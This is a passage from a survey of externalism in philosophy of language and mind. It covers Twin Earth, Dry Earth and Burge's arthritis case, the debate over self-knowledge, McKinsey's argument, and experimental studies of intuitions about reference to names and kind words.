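Putnam included the extension in a word's meaning, which kept assumption II and gave up assumption I. Strangely, someone who speaks both English and German but cannot identify trees may then not know that "beech" and its German translation, "Buche", have the same meaning for him. The result is stranger if the extension is left out, as Putnam took David Lewis to propose, because "elm" and "beech" then mean the same for anyone who cannot tell the trees apart, even though the words are true of different trees. Putnam's choice fits ordinary speech better, since we would normally say that such a person does not realise that "Buche" means beech, and we would never say that "elm" means beech in his English.

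### A planet without water

Boghossian (1997), in *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori*, described Dry Earth, a planet for which the last row of the table is hard to fill in. People there are internally just like us and seem to see a clear liquid in their lakes and coming out of their taps, but the liquid is an illusion. They use the word "water" exactly as we do. If samples determine what "water" means, an externalist has to explain what it means on a planet where there are none.

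An externalist could say that "water" means nothing on Dry Earth. But the people there seem to use the word to reason and make plans, so it is hard to believe that they have no corresponding thoughts. Or she could say that the word means something descriptive there, such as "clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes". An internalist will then ask why it does not mean the same here, since we use it in the same way. Boghossian thought that whether a concept is simple or built out of other concepts should not depend on the surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describe a similar dilemma that Gabriel Segal raised about "unicorn".

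Externalists can reply that the Twin Earth argument never showed that a word can mean water only if water exists. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* argues that such cases show only that contents do not depend on a thinker's intrinsic properties alone. Wikforss agrees that they do not establish what is necessary for meaning water, and notes that Burge allowed for someone who acquires the concept through chemical theory without encountering water. The reply is right, but it does not explain what ordinary people on Dry Earth mean by "water", since they have no such theory.

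Putnam said that if the samples had turned out to share only superficial features, those features would have decided what counts as water. An externalist could answer by extending this to a planet with no samples, and accept that the word has a descriptive meaning there and a different kind of meaning here. Boghossian would object that two people who are internally alike cannot differ in this way. However, externalists already hold that surroundings can affect what kind of meaning a word has, so they would need a further argument to give up that view.

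A different reply treats "water" on Dry Earth as a failed kind word, much as "Vulcan" was a failed name. Speakers there meant to pick out a liquid with a common nature, but there was none, so the word is true of nothing. Besson (2012), in *Empty natural kind terms and dry earth*, argues that externalists have no way to give such words a meaning. Besson would clearly be right if meaning were only extension, because all such words would then mean the same. But Putnam's list of the components of meaning also includes a stereotype and semantic markers, which would distinguish the Dry Earth word "water" from an empty word for a metal.

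Boghossian also used Dry Earth to raise a problem about reflection. If we can know by reflection both that we have the concept of water and that having it requires water to exist, we could apparently work out that water exists without looking. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* denies that reflection alone can show that this concept depends on our surroundings. That seems correct on Putnam's view, since we have to look in the lakes to find out whether they contain any liquid.

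### Dierig's reconstruction

Dierig thinks that Burge was right to extend the conclusion to beliefs but gave poor reasons for it, and offers a new argument. It uses a principle from Kripke: if a normal speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, she believes what it says. When she speaks another language, we first have to translate her sentence. Suppose that Twin Oscar assents to "There is water within one kilometre". Then:

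1. Twin Oscar's sentence is true, because his word "water" refers to XYZ and there is some nearby.
2. The same words in our English, said about the same place, are false, because XYZ is not water.
3. A translation has the same truth value as the original.
4. So our sentence does not translate his.
5. So his assent is no reason to say that he believes there is water nearby.

If we coin the word "twater" for XYZ, we can translate the sentence of Oscar's twin and say that he believes there is twater nearby. Oscar's own assent gives us no reason to say that Oscar believes this.

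This does not yet refute internalism, because each man might have both beliefs, including one that he cannot express. An internalist could defend this by proposing that when someone associates the same images and ways of recognising things with two concepts, any belief she has involving one comes with a matching belief involving the other. Dierig replies that someone who cannot tell elms from beeches would then believe of the tree in front of her both that it is an elm and that it is a beech. She does not believe both, since she knows that elms and beeches are different kinds of tree. The internalist could instead require that the two concepts play the same role in her thinking. But Twin Oscar can put his twater belief into words and could not put a water belief into words, so the two concepts would play different roles. Since nothing else supports the extra beliefs, Dierig concludes that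 we should not attribute them.

Dierig is more careful than Putnam about the step from words to minds, but does not strengthen the most important premise. Dierig acknowledges assuming, without argument, that XYZ is not water and that the causal theory of reference is true of the word "water", as well as Kripke's principle and the claim about translation. Anyone who thinks that "water" covers both liquids can reject line 2. A version about elms would be harder to reject, because hardly anyone would say that "elm" applies to beeches.

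## Burge's argument that thoughts, too, depend on surroundings

Tyler Burge argued in two papers, published in 1979 and 1982, that a person's surroundings help to determine what he thinks as well as what his words mean. Putnam had argued that Oscar and Twin Oscar mean different things by "water", but he described the two men as having the same thoughts. His argument allows this, because a word belongs to a language that many people share, and what a speaker's words mean can differ from what he thinks. For example, a man who complains about his "prostrate" is thinking about his prostate. So a speaker's surroundings might help to determine what his words mean even if his thoughts depended only on what was inside him.

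### From "water" to the belief that water is wet

The fact that the twins are thinking about different liquids does not by itself show that their thoughts differ in content. In Burge's *Other Bodies* (1982), Alfred looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome. If someone had swapped it beforehand for an apple that looked just the same but was rotten inside, his belief would have been false, but he would not have been thinking in a different way. Burge accepts that the content is the same in both cases and that Alfred merely applies it to a different apple. An internalist will want to treat the twins like Alfred, as two men who apply one content to different liquids.

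Colin McGinn complained in 1977 that Putnam should have extended his conclusion from meanings to beliefs. Burge agreed, but thought that McGinn had shown only that the twins' beliefs are about different things, which is also true of Alfred's two beliefs. Burge's own argument relies on "that"-clauses, the part of a report that gives the content of a belief, such as "that water is wet". Words behave unusually in these clauses. Aluminium is the thirteenth element in the periodic table, but someone can believe that many masts are made of aluminium without believing that they are made of the thirteenth element. So the word "aluminium" in the report tells us how he thinks of the metal, as well as which metal he is thinking of. Applied to the twins, the argument is:

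1. The words in a "that"-clause give the content of a belief, including how the believer thinks of what the belief is about.
2. Oscar believes that water is wet.
3. We cannot truly report any of Twin Oscar's beliefs with our word "water" in the "that"-clause, because none of his words means water.
4. So Oscar has a belief with a content that none of Twin Oscar's beliefs has.
5. Beliefs with different contents are different beliefs.
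6. So the twins believe different things, although they are alike inside.

Burge gives two reasons for denying that Twin Oscar has beliefs about water. First, it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept of water, since he has never come across water or met anyone who has. Second, if he did have the concept, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, such as his belief that there is water in his glass. Oscar's matching beliefs would be true, even though both men formed their beliefs in the same way and do equally well with them.

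Dierig rejects both reasons. The first presupposes a theory of how people acquire concepts, which Burge does not defend. Against the second, Dierig argues that a false belief can serve a person as well as a true one. If XYZ replaced the water near Oscar, he would be wrong to think that there was water nearby, but he could still drink what he found. Dierig is right that two people can act equally successfully even if their beliefs are not equally true. But an internalist who says Twin Oscar has beliefs about the liquid on Earth still has to explain why Oscar has none about the liquid on Twin Earth.

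Burge also gives an example in which someone tells each twin that water lacks oxygen, and each believes it. Oscar's belief is false, but Twin Oscar's is true if XYZ contains no oxygen. Neither man is thinking about a particular glass or lake, so the comparison with Alfred's apple does not explain the difference.

The argument's weakest point is its first premise. When we report that Oscar believes there is water nearby, we may be describing both how he thinks and which liquid he has dealt with. If so, different reports could be true of two men who think alike. Defenders of narrow content take this view.

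### The patient with arthritis

The thought experiment in Burge (1979), *Individualism and the mental*, does not need a distant planet or any hidden chemistry. It has three steps.

In the first step, a man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He believes that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. All this may well be true. But he also comes to believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up his belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

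In the second step, we imagine that the same man has lived the same life in a different community. He has the same body, the same pains and the same words running through his head. He again picked up the word "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and heard nothing that counted for or against using it for an ailment of the thigh. The only difference is that doctors, lexicographers and well-informed people in this community also use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. His use of the word for an ailment of the thigh is therefore correct, though it was a mistake in the first community.

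The third step compares what the man believes in the two communities. In the second community, neither "arthritis" nor any other word he knows means arthritis, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. Burge concludes that the man does not believe there that he has arthritis in his thigh, and probably does not believe that his father had arthritis. Later writers call the wider condition "tharthritis". The man therefore has a false belief about arthritis in the first community and a belief about tharthritis, which may be true, in the second. Nothing inside him differs, so what he believes depends partly on how other people use a word. The doctor's correction cannot explain the difference, because Burge allows us to suppose that the patient dies as soon as he voices his fear.

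Burge thought the argument would work with many other kinds of word. His list, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes words for artefacts, colours, social roles and physical movements. If he is right, surroundings affect far more of what people think than Putnam's examples of metals, trees and liquids suggest.

### Understanding only part of a concept

The two communities define "arthritis" differently, but the patient's own idea of the disease is the same in both, so it cannot match both definitions. In at least one community, he must be thinking with a concept he only partly understands. In a passage quoted in Sawyer (2003), *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, Burge called the possibility of such partial understanding "the key to the thought experiment" and added that an ordinary mistake about the facts did not seem to be enough.

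The assumption fits how we normally talk about each other. People worry about inflation or hope to get a mortgage without being able to define either, and we readily report their worries and hopes in those words. But this practice has limits. Burge mentions a man who thinks "orangutan" means a fruit drink and says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. We would conclude that he has the wrong word for his drink, not that he believes he has been drinking apes.

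Burge never specified how much understanding a person needs to have a concept. His argument requires only that some people think with concepts they understand imperfectly, so he did not have to set an exact threshold. But the argument also requires a reason to believe that the patient is one of these people.

### Was the patient wrong only about a word?

Tim Crane, writing in 1991, treated the patient like the man with the fruit drink and argued that he never had the concept of arthritis. According to Crane, the patient has the concept of tharthritis in both communities, since he is disposed to behave in exactly the same way in both. When he tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh, the belief he is trying to express may be true. His mistake is to think that "arthritis" is the English word for tharthritis. Kent Bach supported this reading by arguing that someone who is prepared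 to infer from a pain in the thigh that he has arthritis there seems to be using some other concept.

This is the best internalist reading of the case, because it explains everything the patient says and does without giving him different beliefs in the two communities. Burge's reply relies on how the patient takes the correction. He gives up his belief, rather than telling his doctor that he was right about his thigh and merely put it badly. By contrast, an Englishman in New York who orders chips and gets a bag of crisps will say that this is not what he meant. He was wrong only about a word, and he still wants what he wanted before. In Burge's view, the patient has taken on a responsibility to the conventions of his community, so its standards apply to his thoughts as well as his words.

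The reply has some force, but a person's readiness to be corrected cannot settle what concept he has. Wikforss points out that people who misuse a word typically accept correction, however badly they have misunderstood it. The man with the fruit drink would accept correction too, yet he has no beliefs about drinking apes. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* raises the same question of whether accepting correction is enough to make someone's understanding standard. It is also unclear what the patient is deferring about. In Michael McKinsey's retelling, the patient defers to his doctor's "linguistic authority". If the doctor's authority is only linguistic, the patient may have learned only how to use a word.

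A better argument for Burge is that Crane's reading would force us to reinterpret a great deal of what people say. Sawyer observes that for almost any word, many people would apply it slightly differently in unusual cases. If each difference meant a different concept, few people would share exactly the same beliefs. A father and son who both said that the father had arthritis might not be agreeing. Crane could answer that people can communicate well enough with concepts that largely overlap. That is possible, but it is far from how we ordinarily report beliefs, and the patient knows so much about arthritis that it is more natural to say he has a false belief about it.

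Donald Davidson, himself an externalist, also criticised Burge for letting social usage determine what an individual thinks. He held that we understand a speaker by finding the best interpretation of the speaker's own behaviour. In *Individualism and Interpretation*, Jackman argues that one can accept this method and still allow for the social character of language. That seems right about the patient, because his willingness to follow other speakers is a fact about him that an interpreter should consider.

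Wikforss has a different objection, which allows that the patient has the ordinary concept of arthritis. He may understand it perfectly well but be wrong about medicine. The second community could then be our own in the future, after doctors have discovered that arthritis also affects the ligaments. People in the two communities would have different theories of the same disease, and the patient would have the same concept in both.

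Sawyer replies that Burge is entitled to stipulate that "arthritis" in the first community is true only of ailments of the joints. The people there may be unable to tell whether their theory is correct, but the person telling the story decides what is true in it. We can avoid the doubt about medicine by changing the example to a woman who calls broad, overstuffed armchairs "sofas". No discovery about furniture will show that she is right. However, Crane's reading is more attractive here, because it is natural to say that she is wrong only about how people use the word "sofa". To answer both critics, Burge needs a mistake that is more than verbal but does not concern the science of the thing. "Arthritis" is a good choice, but readers understandably disagree about it.

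Burge later devised an example in which nobody misunderstands a word. A man knows how everyone uses "sofa" and can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone, but he begins to suspect that they are really works of art or religious objects and not for sitting on. He proposes sensible tests, which prove him wrong. Burge then imagines a duplicate of the man in a community where the things that look like sofas are works of art, most of which would collapse if anyone sat on them. The duplicate has the same suspicion, and he is right. Burge concludes that only the first man is thinking about sofas, since there are none where the duplicate lives.

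Crane cannot say that the first man is wrong about a word, because the man knows exactly how people use it. But as Sawyer acknowledges, the two men now live among different objects, as well as neighbours who talk differently. So the example is closer to Twin Earth, and extends its conclusion to man-made things. It gives less support to the claim that other people's use of words is enough to change what someone thinks.

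Philosophers describe the reception of these arguments very differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Tyler Burge* reports that few philosophers in the early twenty-first century denied Burge's general view. A substantial minority of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey still supported internalism, however. Dierig writes that most participants in the debate think Burge's 1979 thought experiments rest on dubious intuitions. Both descriptions could be roughly right, because many philosophers accept externalism for other reasons.

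### Oscar moves to Twin Earth

People normally know what they are thinking without having to investigate. Wright, Smith and Macdonald (2000), in *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds*, write that each of us "effortlessly knows an enormous amount" about our own beliefs, hopes and fears. If the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings, it may seem that she would have to examine those surroundings to find out what she thinks.

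In the late 1980s, Burge and Paul Boghossian discussed a case that makes the problem vivid. Secret agents move Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep. At first his word "water" still means water. But he goes on to spend years drinking XYZ and talking about it with the local people, until the word comes to mean twater, the liquid on Twin Earth. If Burge is right, his thoughts change too. Oscar notices nothing. Philosophers call this slow switching, and critics of externalism use it to argue as follows:

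1. Oscar cannot tell from the armchair, that is, without investigating his surroundings, whether he is thinking about water or twater.
2. If he cannot tell this from the armchair, he does not know from the armchair what he is thinking.
3. So he does not know from the armchair what he is thinking.

Burge rejects the second premise. His example is the judgement "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". To make this judgement, Oscar has to think that water is wet, just as he would have to write "water is wet" in order to write the whole sentence. So the judgement is true whenever he makes it, and Burge calls such judgements self-verifying. This holds whichever concept Oscar's surroundings have given him. He uses the same concept in the thought and in the judgement about it, so he cannot think about twater and mistakenly judge that he is thinking about water.

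Burge compares knowing one's own thoughts with perception. A driver can know by sight that there is a barn ahead without checking that nobody has filled the countryside with fake barn fronts. Conditions around her have to be normal for her to know this, but she need not know that they are. Similarly, Oscar's thoughts depend on his surroundings, but he need not know anything about those surroundings to know what he is thinking.

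As Boghossian pointed out, this account covers very little of what we know about our own minds. Judging that you believe something, or that you are afraid, does not make it so. The account also does not cover what you thought yesterday. There is also some doubt about whether self-verifying judgements amount to knowledge. *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004) compares them to "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it. A kidnapped man in the boot of a car can be certain that this sentence is true when he thinks it, without knowing where he is.

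Externalists concede part of this. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens distinguished knowing what you are thinking from being able to tell that thought apart from others you might have had instead. They held that Oscar has only the first kind of knowledge, and that it does not require the second. This is plausible in ordinary cases, since someone who cannot tell elms from beeches can still know that she is wondering about elms.

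Boghossian also gave an argument about memory. Suppose that before the switch Oscar knows he is thinking that water is wet. Years later he has only twater thoughts, so it seems that he no longer knows he once had this thought about water. But he has forgotten nothing. If people who forget nothing still know what they knew before, then Oscar didn't know what he was thinking even before the switch.

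The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes several replies. Anthony Brueckner argued that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who knows that she is looking at a barn may stop knowing it when she enters a district full of fake ones, and Oscar may lose knowledge in a similar way when he is moved to Twin Earth. Peter Ludlow suggested that the contents of memories change with the surroundings. If Oscar once believed that people can drown in water, he will now remember that they can drown in twater, which is more useful to him where he lives. Burge held that memory preserves the old content, so Oscar can still remember his thought about water and know that he had it.

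Burge's view fits better with what memory is for, but it has a drawback. Suppose Oscar remembers swimming in water as a child, sees a glass of XYZ, and concludes that the glass contains the kind of liquid he used to swim in. If memory preserves the old content, "water" changes its meaning partway through his reasoning, and he cannot notice this by reflection. So externalists must accept that a careful person can make a mistake in reasoning that no amount of further thought would reveal.

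A simpler answer to both arguments is that nobody is secretly moving us to other planets, so we need not rule this out to know what we think. Ludlow replied that less dramatic switches are common. "Chicory" and "endive" have swapped meanings in British and American English, so someone who moved between the two countries and could not tell the plants apart might come to think about a different plant without noticing. Ted Warfield answered that even if such switches are common, they show only that people sometimes lack this knowledge, not that externalism makes it impossible. He is right, but this does not entirely remove the worry. Descartes thought that he could know what he was thinking even if a demon was deceiving him about everything else, whereas on this answer he would lose that knowledge if the deception became likely enough.

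### Proving from the armchair that water exists

McKinsey's argument, first published in 1991, assumes that Oscar does know his own thoughts. Boghossian's problem about reflection and Dry Earth is a version of it. Applied to water, it runs:

1. Oscar can know from the armchair that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. If externalism is true, he can also know from the armchair that nobody can think this unless water exists.
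3. So if externalism is true, he can know from the armchair that water exists.

Oscar plainly cannot discover this without ever looking. So McKinsey concludes that externalism is incompatible with armchair knowledge of our own thoughts.

Brueckner objected to the second premise in 1992, saying that the Twin Earth argument does not show that thinking about water is impossible without water. Externalists give the same reply about Dry Earth. In Burge's view, a theory of the H₂O molecule could be enough for someone to think about water.

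Critics have tried to repair the premise by widening it. Jessica Brown and Boghossian suggested that a person with no theory of molecules can have the concept only if either water exists or a community of people has the concept. Oscar can tell by reflection alone that he has no such theory, so he could deduce that water or other people exist, which is hardly more acceptable than deducing that water exists. Externalists answer that nobody has shown that these are the only ways to get the concept.

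McKinsey also posed a dilemma about what externalists mean when they say that Oscar's thought depends on his surroundings. If the dependence follows from the concepts alone, we can know about it without investigating the world. If it is merely a fact about what is possible, externalism is trivial, because everyone accepts that Oscar could not have had any thoughts unless he had been born. But an externalist can choose the second option without making the view trivial. Oscar's birth is necessary for all his thoughts, whereas his dealings with water help explain why this one is about water rather than something else.

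A version of the argument for the arthritis case might seem stronger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge held that to think about arthritis, a person must be related to others who are better able to specify the disease. But this can apply only to people who do not fully understand the concept, since the best specialists have nobody better to rely on. The patient cannot tell from the armchair that he is one of those people, because he thinks he knows what arthritis is.

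Crispin Wright and Martin Davies accepted both of McKinsey's premises for the sake of argument, but denied that Oscar could use them to learn that water exists. Suppose a woman reads on a thermometer that it is 20 degrees and concludes that the thermometer is right, because it shows the true temperature. Her conclusion follows, but she has learned nothing about the thermometer, because she trusted it from the start. On their view, Oscar similarly assumes that water exists when he takes himself to be thinking about it.

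Opponents ask what entitles Oscar to take this for granted. If he needs evidence from his surroundings, he does not know his own thought from the armchair. If he does not need it, he is entitled from the armchair to believe that water exists, the result externalists wanted to avoid. Wright accepts that Oscar has such an entitlement, but thinks it is weak and lapses as soon as there is a serious reason for doubt. Sawyer also thinks Oscar's reasoning can give him some weak support for believing that water exists, though not enough to refute a sceptic.

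Brueckner's reply is better because it does not commit externalists to either of these positions. But Burge himself may still have a problem. In *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, Larkin rejects McKinsey's charge against him but argues that other parts of his account of self-knowledge would give us a privileged way to know about the external world.

Some philosophers who accept McKinsey's reasoning give up armchair self-knowledge rather than externalism. Pierre Jacob wrote in 2004 that he found externalism more plausible than any claim about introspection. Psychologists have also found that people are often wrong about their own minds. But much of that research concerns people's explanations of why they did something, so it gives us less reason to doubt that Oscar knows what he is thinking as he thinks it.

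## Experiments on how people use names and kind words

The arguments for externalism depend on judgements about cases. Kripke thinks a speaker who knows Gödel only as the author of a proof is still talking about Gödel even if Schmidt wrote the proof. Putnam thinks XYZ is not water, and Burge thinks the patient has a false belief about arthritis. All three expect their readers to agree. If many competent speakers disagree, a philosopher who relies on these judgements has to explain why her own should count for more.

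### The Gödel question in New Jersey and Hong Kong

In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues put the Gödel case to undergraduates. They predicted that Western students would side with Kripke more often than East Asian students would, because the psychologist Richard Nisbett and others had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. Kripke's account relies on causal history, whereas descriptivism relies on a match with a description.

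Each student read four short stories in English, two modelled on the Gödel case and two on the Jonah case. One story retold Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt and added a man called John, who has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" or about the person who took the manuscript.

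Students earned one point for each answer that agreed with Kripke, so they could score from 0 to 2 on the Gödel stories. The 31 Western students at Rutgers University averaged 1.13, and the 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong averaged 0.63, a statistically significant difference. An earlier pilot study with other students had a similar result. On the Jonah stories, the two groups did not differ significantly (1.23 and 1.32). Perhaps these stories were too long and complicated, or perhaps students everywhere dislike saying that a speaker is talking about nobody.

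The Americans were almost evenly divided. This is at least as awkward for Kripke as the difference between the two universities, since he wrote as if the answer were obvious. Machery and colleagues discussed the reply that only philosophers' considered judgements matter, and wrote that such a project "smacks of narcissism in the extreme". Philosophers have trained for years with people who accept Kripke's answer, so their training could explain their agreement. Mallon, Machery and colleagues later argued in *Against Arguments from Reference* that philosophers should stop drawing conclusions about other subjects from theories of reference, because those theories rest on judgements that vary.

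Max Deutsch, Genoveva Martí and others replied that Kripke never relied on a poll. On their reading, his case against descriptivism consists of arguments, above all the one from ignorance and error. This reply is incomplete, because that argument has a premise about whom ignorant and mistaken speakers refer to, and somebody has to judge whether it is true. But the premise does not depend on the Schmidt story, because everyday speech also supports it. People correct each other's mistakes about Peano and ask who Feynman was, whatever they say in a survey about an imaginary theft.

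### What "talking about" means

The question about John can be taken to concern either the person he has in mind or the bearer of the name he uses, a distinction Kripke had drawn in the case of Smith and Jones. A student might choose Schmidt because they think John has the author of the proof in mind, while agreeing that "Gödel" is Gödel's name. Kripke's theory concerns only what the name refers to.

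The question is also unclear about whose point of view it takes. In 2011 Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood asked participants how they had understood it. Of 73 people, 44 said it was about who John thinks he is talking about, not who he is actually talking about. John thinks he is talking about the man who proved the theorem, so these participants could have chosen Schmidt without rejecting Kripke's view. When Sytsma and Livengood made clear that the question took the narrator's point of view, 74% of participants gave Kripke's answer, compared with 39% for the original wording. In 2015 Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch tried to remove the confusion between what a speaker has in mind and what the name refers to. In one of their versions, 74% of Western participants also gave Kripke's answer, but the difference between cultures remained.

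van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, combined 13 studies with 4,691 participants. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with Kripke, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the Western share divided by the East Asian share, calculated only from stories that researchers gave to both groups.

| Stories | Western participants | East Asian participants | Ratio |
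|---|---|---|---|
| All stories | 58% (52–62) | 50% (41–59) | 1.18 (1.09–1.27) |
| Gödel stories in the original design | 55% (50–59) | 36% (32–41) | 1.36 (1.20–1.54) |
| Gödel stories from the narrator's point of view | 66% (60–72) | 39% (28–52) | 1.31 (1.17–1.47) |

The cultural difference is real and persists when the question is clearer, though the last row comes from only six stories. But it appears only in stories like Gödel's, and the groups did not differ on the others, most of which were Jonah stories. Results also varied widely between studies. van Dongen and colleagues calculated that in another comparison, with any of the stories, the ratio could easily fall anywhere between 0.96 and 1.44, so it would not be surprising if a study failed to find the difference, as a replication with Dutch participants did. Differences in design explained part of the variation, but no single feature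 explained it for both groups.

The difference seems to start early. In *What is in a name*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed tests for young children that did not require them to reason about what might have happened or to talk about words. They reported that the children already differed in the same way as adults, so university courses are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Asking people to use the name

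Martí raised a more basic objection in 2009. People who answer the question about John are giving an opinion about reference, but a theory of reference is supposed to explain how people use names. Devitt agrees. A cyclist can ride well and be wrong about how she keeps her balance, and similarly a person who uses names well has no special insight into what makes them refer. On this view, judgements about reference count as evidence only if we have checked them against what people say when they use names to talk about the world.

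Martí suggested a different ending for the story, in which the fraud comes to light and John exclaims that it is a sad day because Gödel was a thief and a liar. The experimenter then asks participants what they think of John's reaction. A participant who answers that John is right, and that Gödel was a thief, has used the name for the man who stole the proof without having to think about reference.

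Machery, Christopher Olivola and Molly De Blanc replied in the same year with an experiment in India, Mongolia and France. In their story a Hong Kong student, Ivy, has heard only that Tsu Ch'ung Chih determined the times of the solstices, a discovery he had stolen. They asked some participants whom Ivy is talking about, and others whether she speaks truly when she says that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer. About a third of those asked the second question answered "true", as descriptivism predicts, and answers to the two questions followed much the same pattern in each country. If the second question measures how people use names, then their use varies as much as their opinions about reference do.

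Martí denied that the test measures use, because participants still have to reflect on what Ivy says. Devitt and Porot (2018) disagree in *The Reference of Proper Names*. Someone who says "that's true" after another person has spoken makes the same claim, so a participant who calls Ivy's sentence true has in effect said that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer. Devitt and Porot concede that the test is imperfect, since it supplies the participant's words. A participant may also call the sentence true because it is true as far as Ivy knows, which again confuses the two points of view.

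Devitt and Porot therefore asked Americans to answer in their own words. They also changed the story, because in earlier versions the narrator says that Tsu Ch'ung Chih stole the discovery, and so already uses the name for the thief, which a consistent descriptivist would not do. In the new version, the narrator introduces "a man called 'Tsu Ch'ung Chih'" and from then on says only "that man" or "he". A second story, about an ancient leader called Ambiorix whose famous battles turn out to be legends, served as the Jonah case. After an attention check, 215 participants remained, and each answered one question.

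When asked for their opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih, 19 of 20 participants gave answers that fit Kripke's account and not descriptivism, typically by condemning him. The researchers could classify 14 participants' answers about Ambiorix, and all 14 followed the same pattern. On three of the four true-or-false questions, between 81% and 96% of answers fit Kripke's account. On the fourth, whether Ambiorix was "a legendary person who did not really exist", 67% did. That share rose to 81% in a new sample when the researchers dropped the confusing word "legendary".

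A descriptivist can reply that the participants had learned a new description from the story. If "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" now means "the man who stole the discovery", descriptivism also predicts that people will condemn him. To answer this, Devitt and Porot asked a new group what they would say about Tsu Ch'ung Chih to someone from Hong Kong who would know only the old description. Of the 19 usable answers, 89% again fitted Kripke's account. This makes the reply less plausible but does not refute it, because a person can explain a theft to a stranger while using a name in her own way. The samples are also very small, and because all the participants were American, the experiment cannot show whether people in Hong Kong use names differently.

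In the same study, when Devitt and Porot asked directly whom the name refers to, 80% gave Kripke's answer, and 90% did so in a repeat. In their pilot, which used a slightly different story and a shorter question, 53% had given that answer. They could not explain why such small changes to the survey made so much difference.

### Detectives, battles and board games

Domaneschi, Vignolo and Di Paola (2017), in *Testing the causal theory of reference*, gave 30 Italian students six stories in which a name and a description fit different people. In one, a detective's clients want to find young Marco Salvi, who they think painted a famous painting, but the detective discovers that old Eugenio Marini painted it. The researchers divided the students at random into two groups and asked the first whom they would look for if they had to find "the painter of The Woman on the Beach, Mr. Marco Salvi". Across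 the six stories, this group chose a picture of the name's bearer 58% of the time, a picture of the person who fitted the description 27% of the time, and otherwise a covered box, which stood for both or neither. The second group's question made the description matter more, for instance by adding that the clients wanted a similar painting. This group chose the bearer only 17% of the time and the person who fitted the description 67% of the time.

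This reversal hardly means that the name now refers to someone else, because people who want a painting want the person who can paint it, whatever his name is. A second experiment, with 61 participants, tried to separate what the clients want from what the name refers to by adding a follow-up question. In the scenario, people believe that a battle took place in the city of Yalmo, but it took place on the island of Grund. Participants first chose where they would go if someone sent them to "Yalmo, the place of the 99-days battle", and then chose the name they would use to report where they had been.

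With names of people, participants most often chose the bearer and then used his name. With names of places, they most often went to the island but then said they had been to Grund. Few went to the island and called it Yalmo, the combination that would count against the causal theory. The follow-up question is a good way to tell the two kinds of reference apart. But participants had already read that the island was called Grund, and the story used "Yalmo" for the city, so a descriptivist could object, as Devitt and Porot did to the earlier Gödel stories, that the wording favours the causal theory.

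In *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, Toorman and Haukioja question whether any of these stories test reference. They replaced the names with invented words for tools and games, which presumably apply to whatever has the right function or rules. In one version, students hear that an instrument called a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, when in fact such instruments measure the spectrum of light. If the stories test reference, few people should say that a magnometer measures light, the answer that supposedly supports the causal theory.

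Many did, and in the larger of two experiments, with more than a thousand British participants, a majority gave this answer in ten of the twelve versions with tool or game words. In a third experiment, participants learned of a new instrument that measures magnetic fields in a quite different way, and 60% said that it was a magnometer too. For the other tool and for three games, the figures were between 78% and 98%. So most participants did not limit tool and game words to things built like the original samples, though a causal theory of such words might suggest that limit. Toorman and Haukioja suspect that participants in the Gödel experiments simply repeat what the narrator has told them. Someone who reads that a man called Tsu Ch'ung Chih stole a discovery, and then says that he was a thief, may not have made any judgment about what the name refers to.

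This is the most serious criticism of the programme, and it applies as much to the evidence for Kripke as to the evidence against him. But it may not apply equally to every question. When asked the original question, whom John is talking about, 74% of the British participants gave Kripke's answer for the name, compared with 49% for a tool word and 31% for a game word. That gap suggests that the answers partly reflect something about names, even if part of every score comes from the way the story is told. Toorman and Haukioja did not test free answers like those in Devitt and Porot's study, but the worry about repetition applies to those too.

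One way round the problem is to avoid asking for an answer. In *Eye-tracking evidence for the causal-historical theory of reference*, Domaneschi, D'Agruma and colleagues (2025) recorded participants' eye movements and asked them whether sentences were true. The eye movements fitted Kripke's account, while the truth judgements fitted descriptivism. As the researchers point out, the two methods cannot both be reliable guides to reference. They trust the eye movements more because these leave participants little room to theorise. But people also look at things that a word brings to mind without referring to them, so this evidence needs support from other sources.

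D'Agruma argues in *An Experimental Defense of the Causal-Historical Theory of Reference for Proper Names* that the results conflict partly because people can judge a sentence true from two points of view. Jonah stories can be written to avoid this ambiguity, according to D'Agruma, and Chinese and Italian participants' answers to such stories supported the causal theory. This fits the meta-analysis, which found the cultural difference only in Gödel stories. The difference is more likely to come from how people read that kind of story than from how whole populations use names.

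### What people call water

Putnam's argument about water depends on the premise that "water" is not true of XYZ. In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people how much H₂O they thought various liquids contained. They thought tea contained more than some liquids they called water. Where a liquid comes from and what people use it for also affected what they called it. These results are a problem for the simple view that people call a liquid "water" whenever it is mostly H₂O. They are less of a problem for Putnam, who could say that tea is water with something added, and that we have a more useful word for it. Malt's liquids all came from Earth, so the study did not test whether people would accept a liquid with no H₂O as water.

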